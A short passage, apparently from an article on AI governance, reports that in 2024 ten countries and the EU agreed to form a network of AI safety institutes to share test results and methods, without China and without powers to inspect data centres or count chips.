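Governments have made more progress on testing models together. In 2024 ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes, which Belfield saw as the first step towards the agency he had proposed. The institutes planned to share test results and develop common methods. China was not a founding member, and the network had no mandate to inspect another country's data centres or count its chips.
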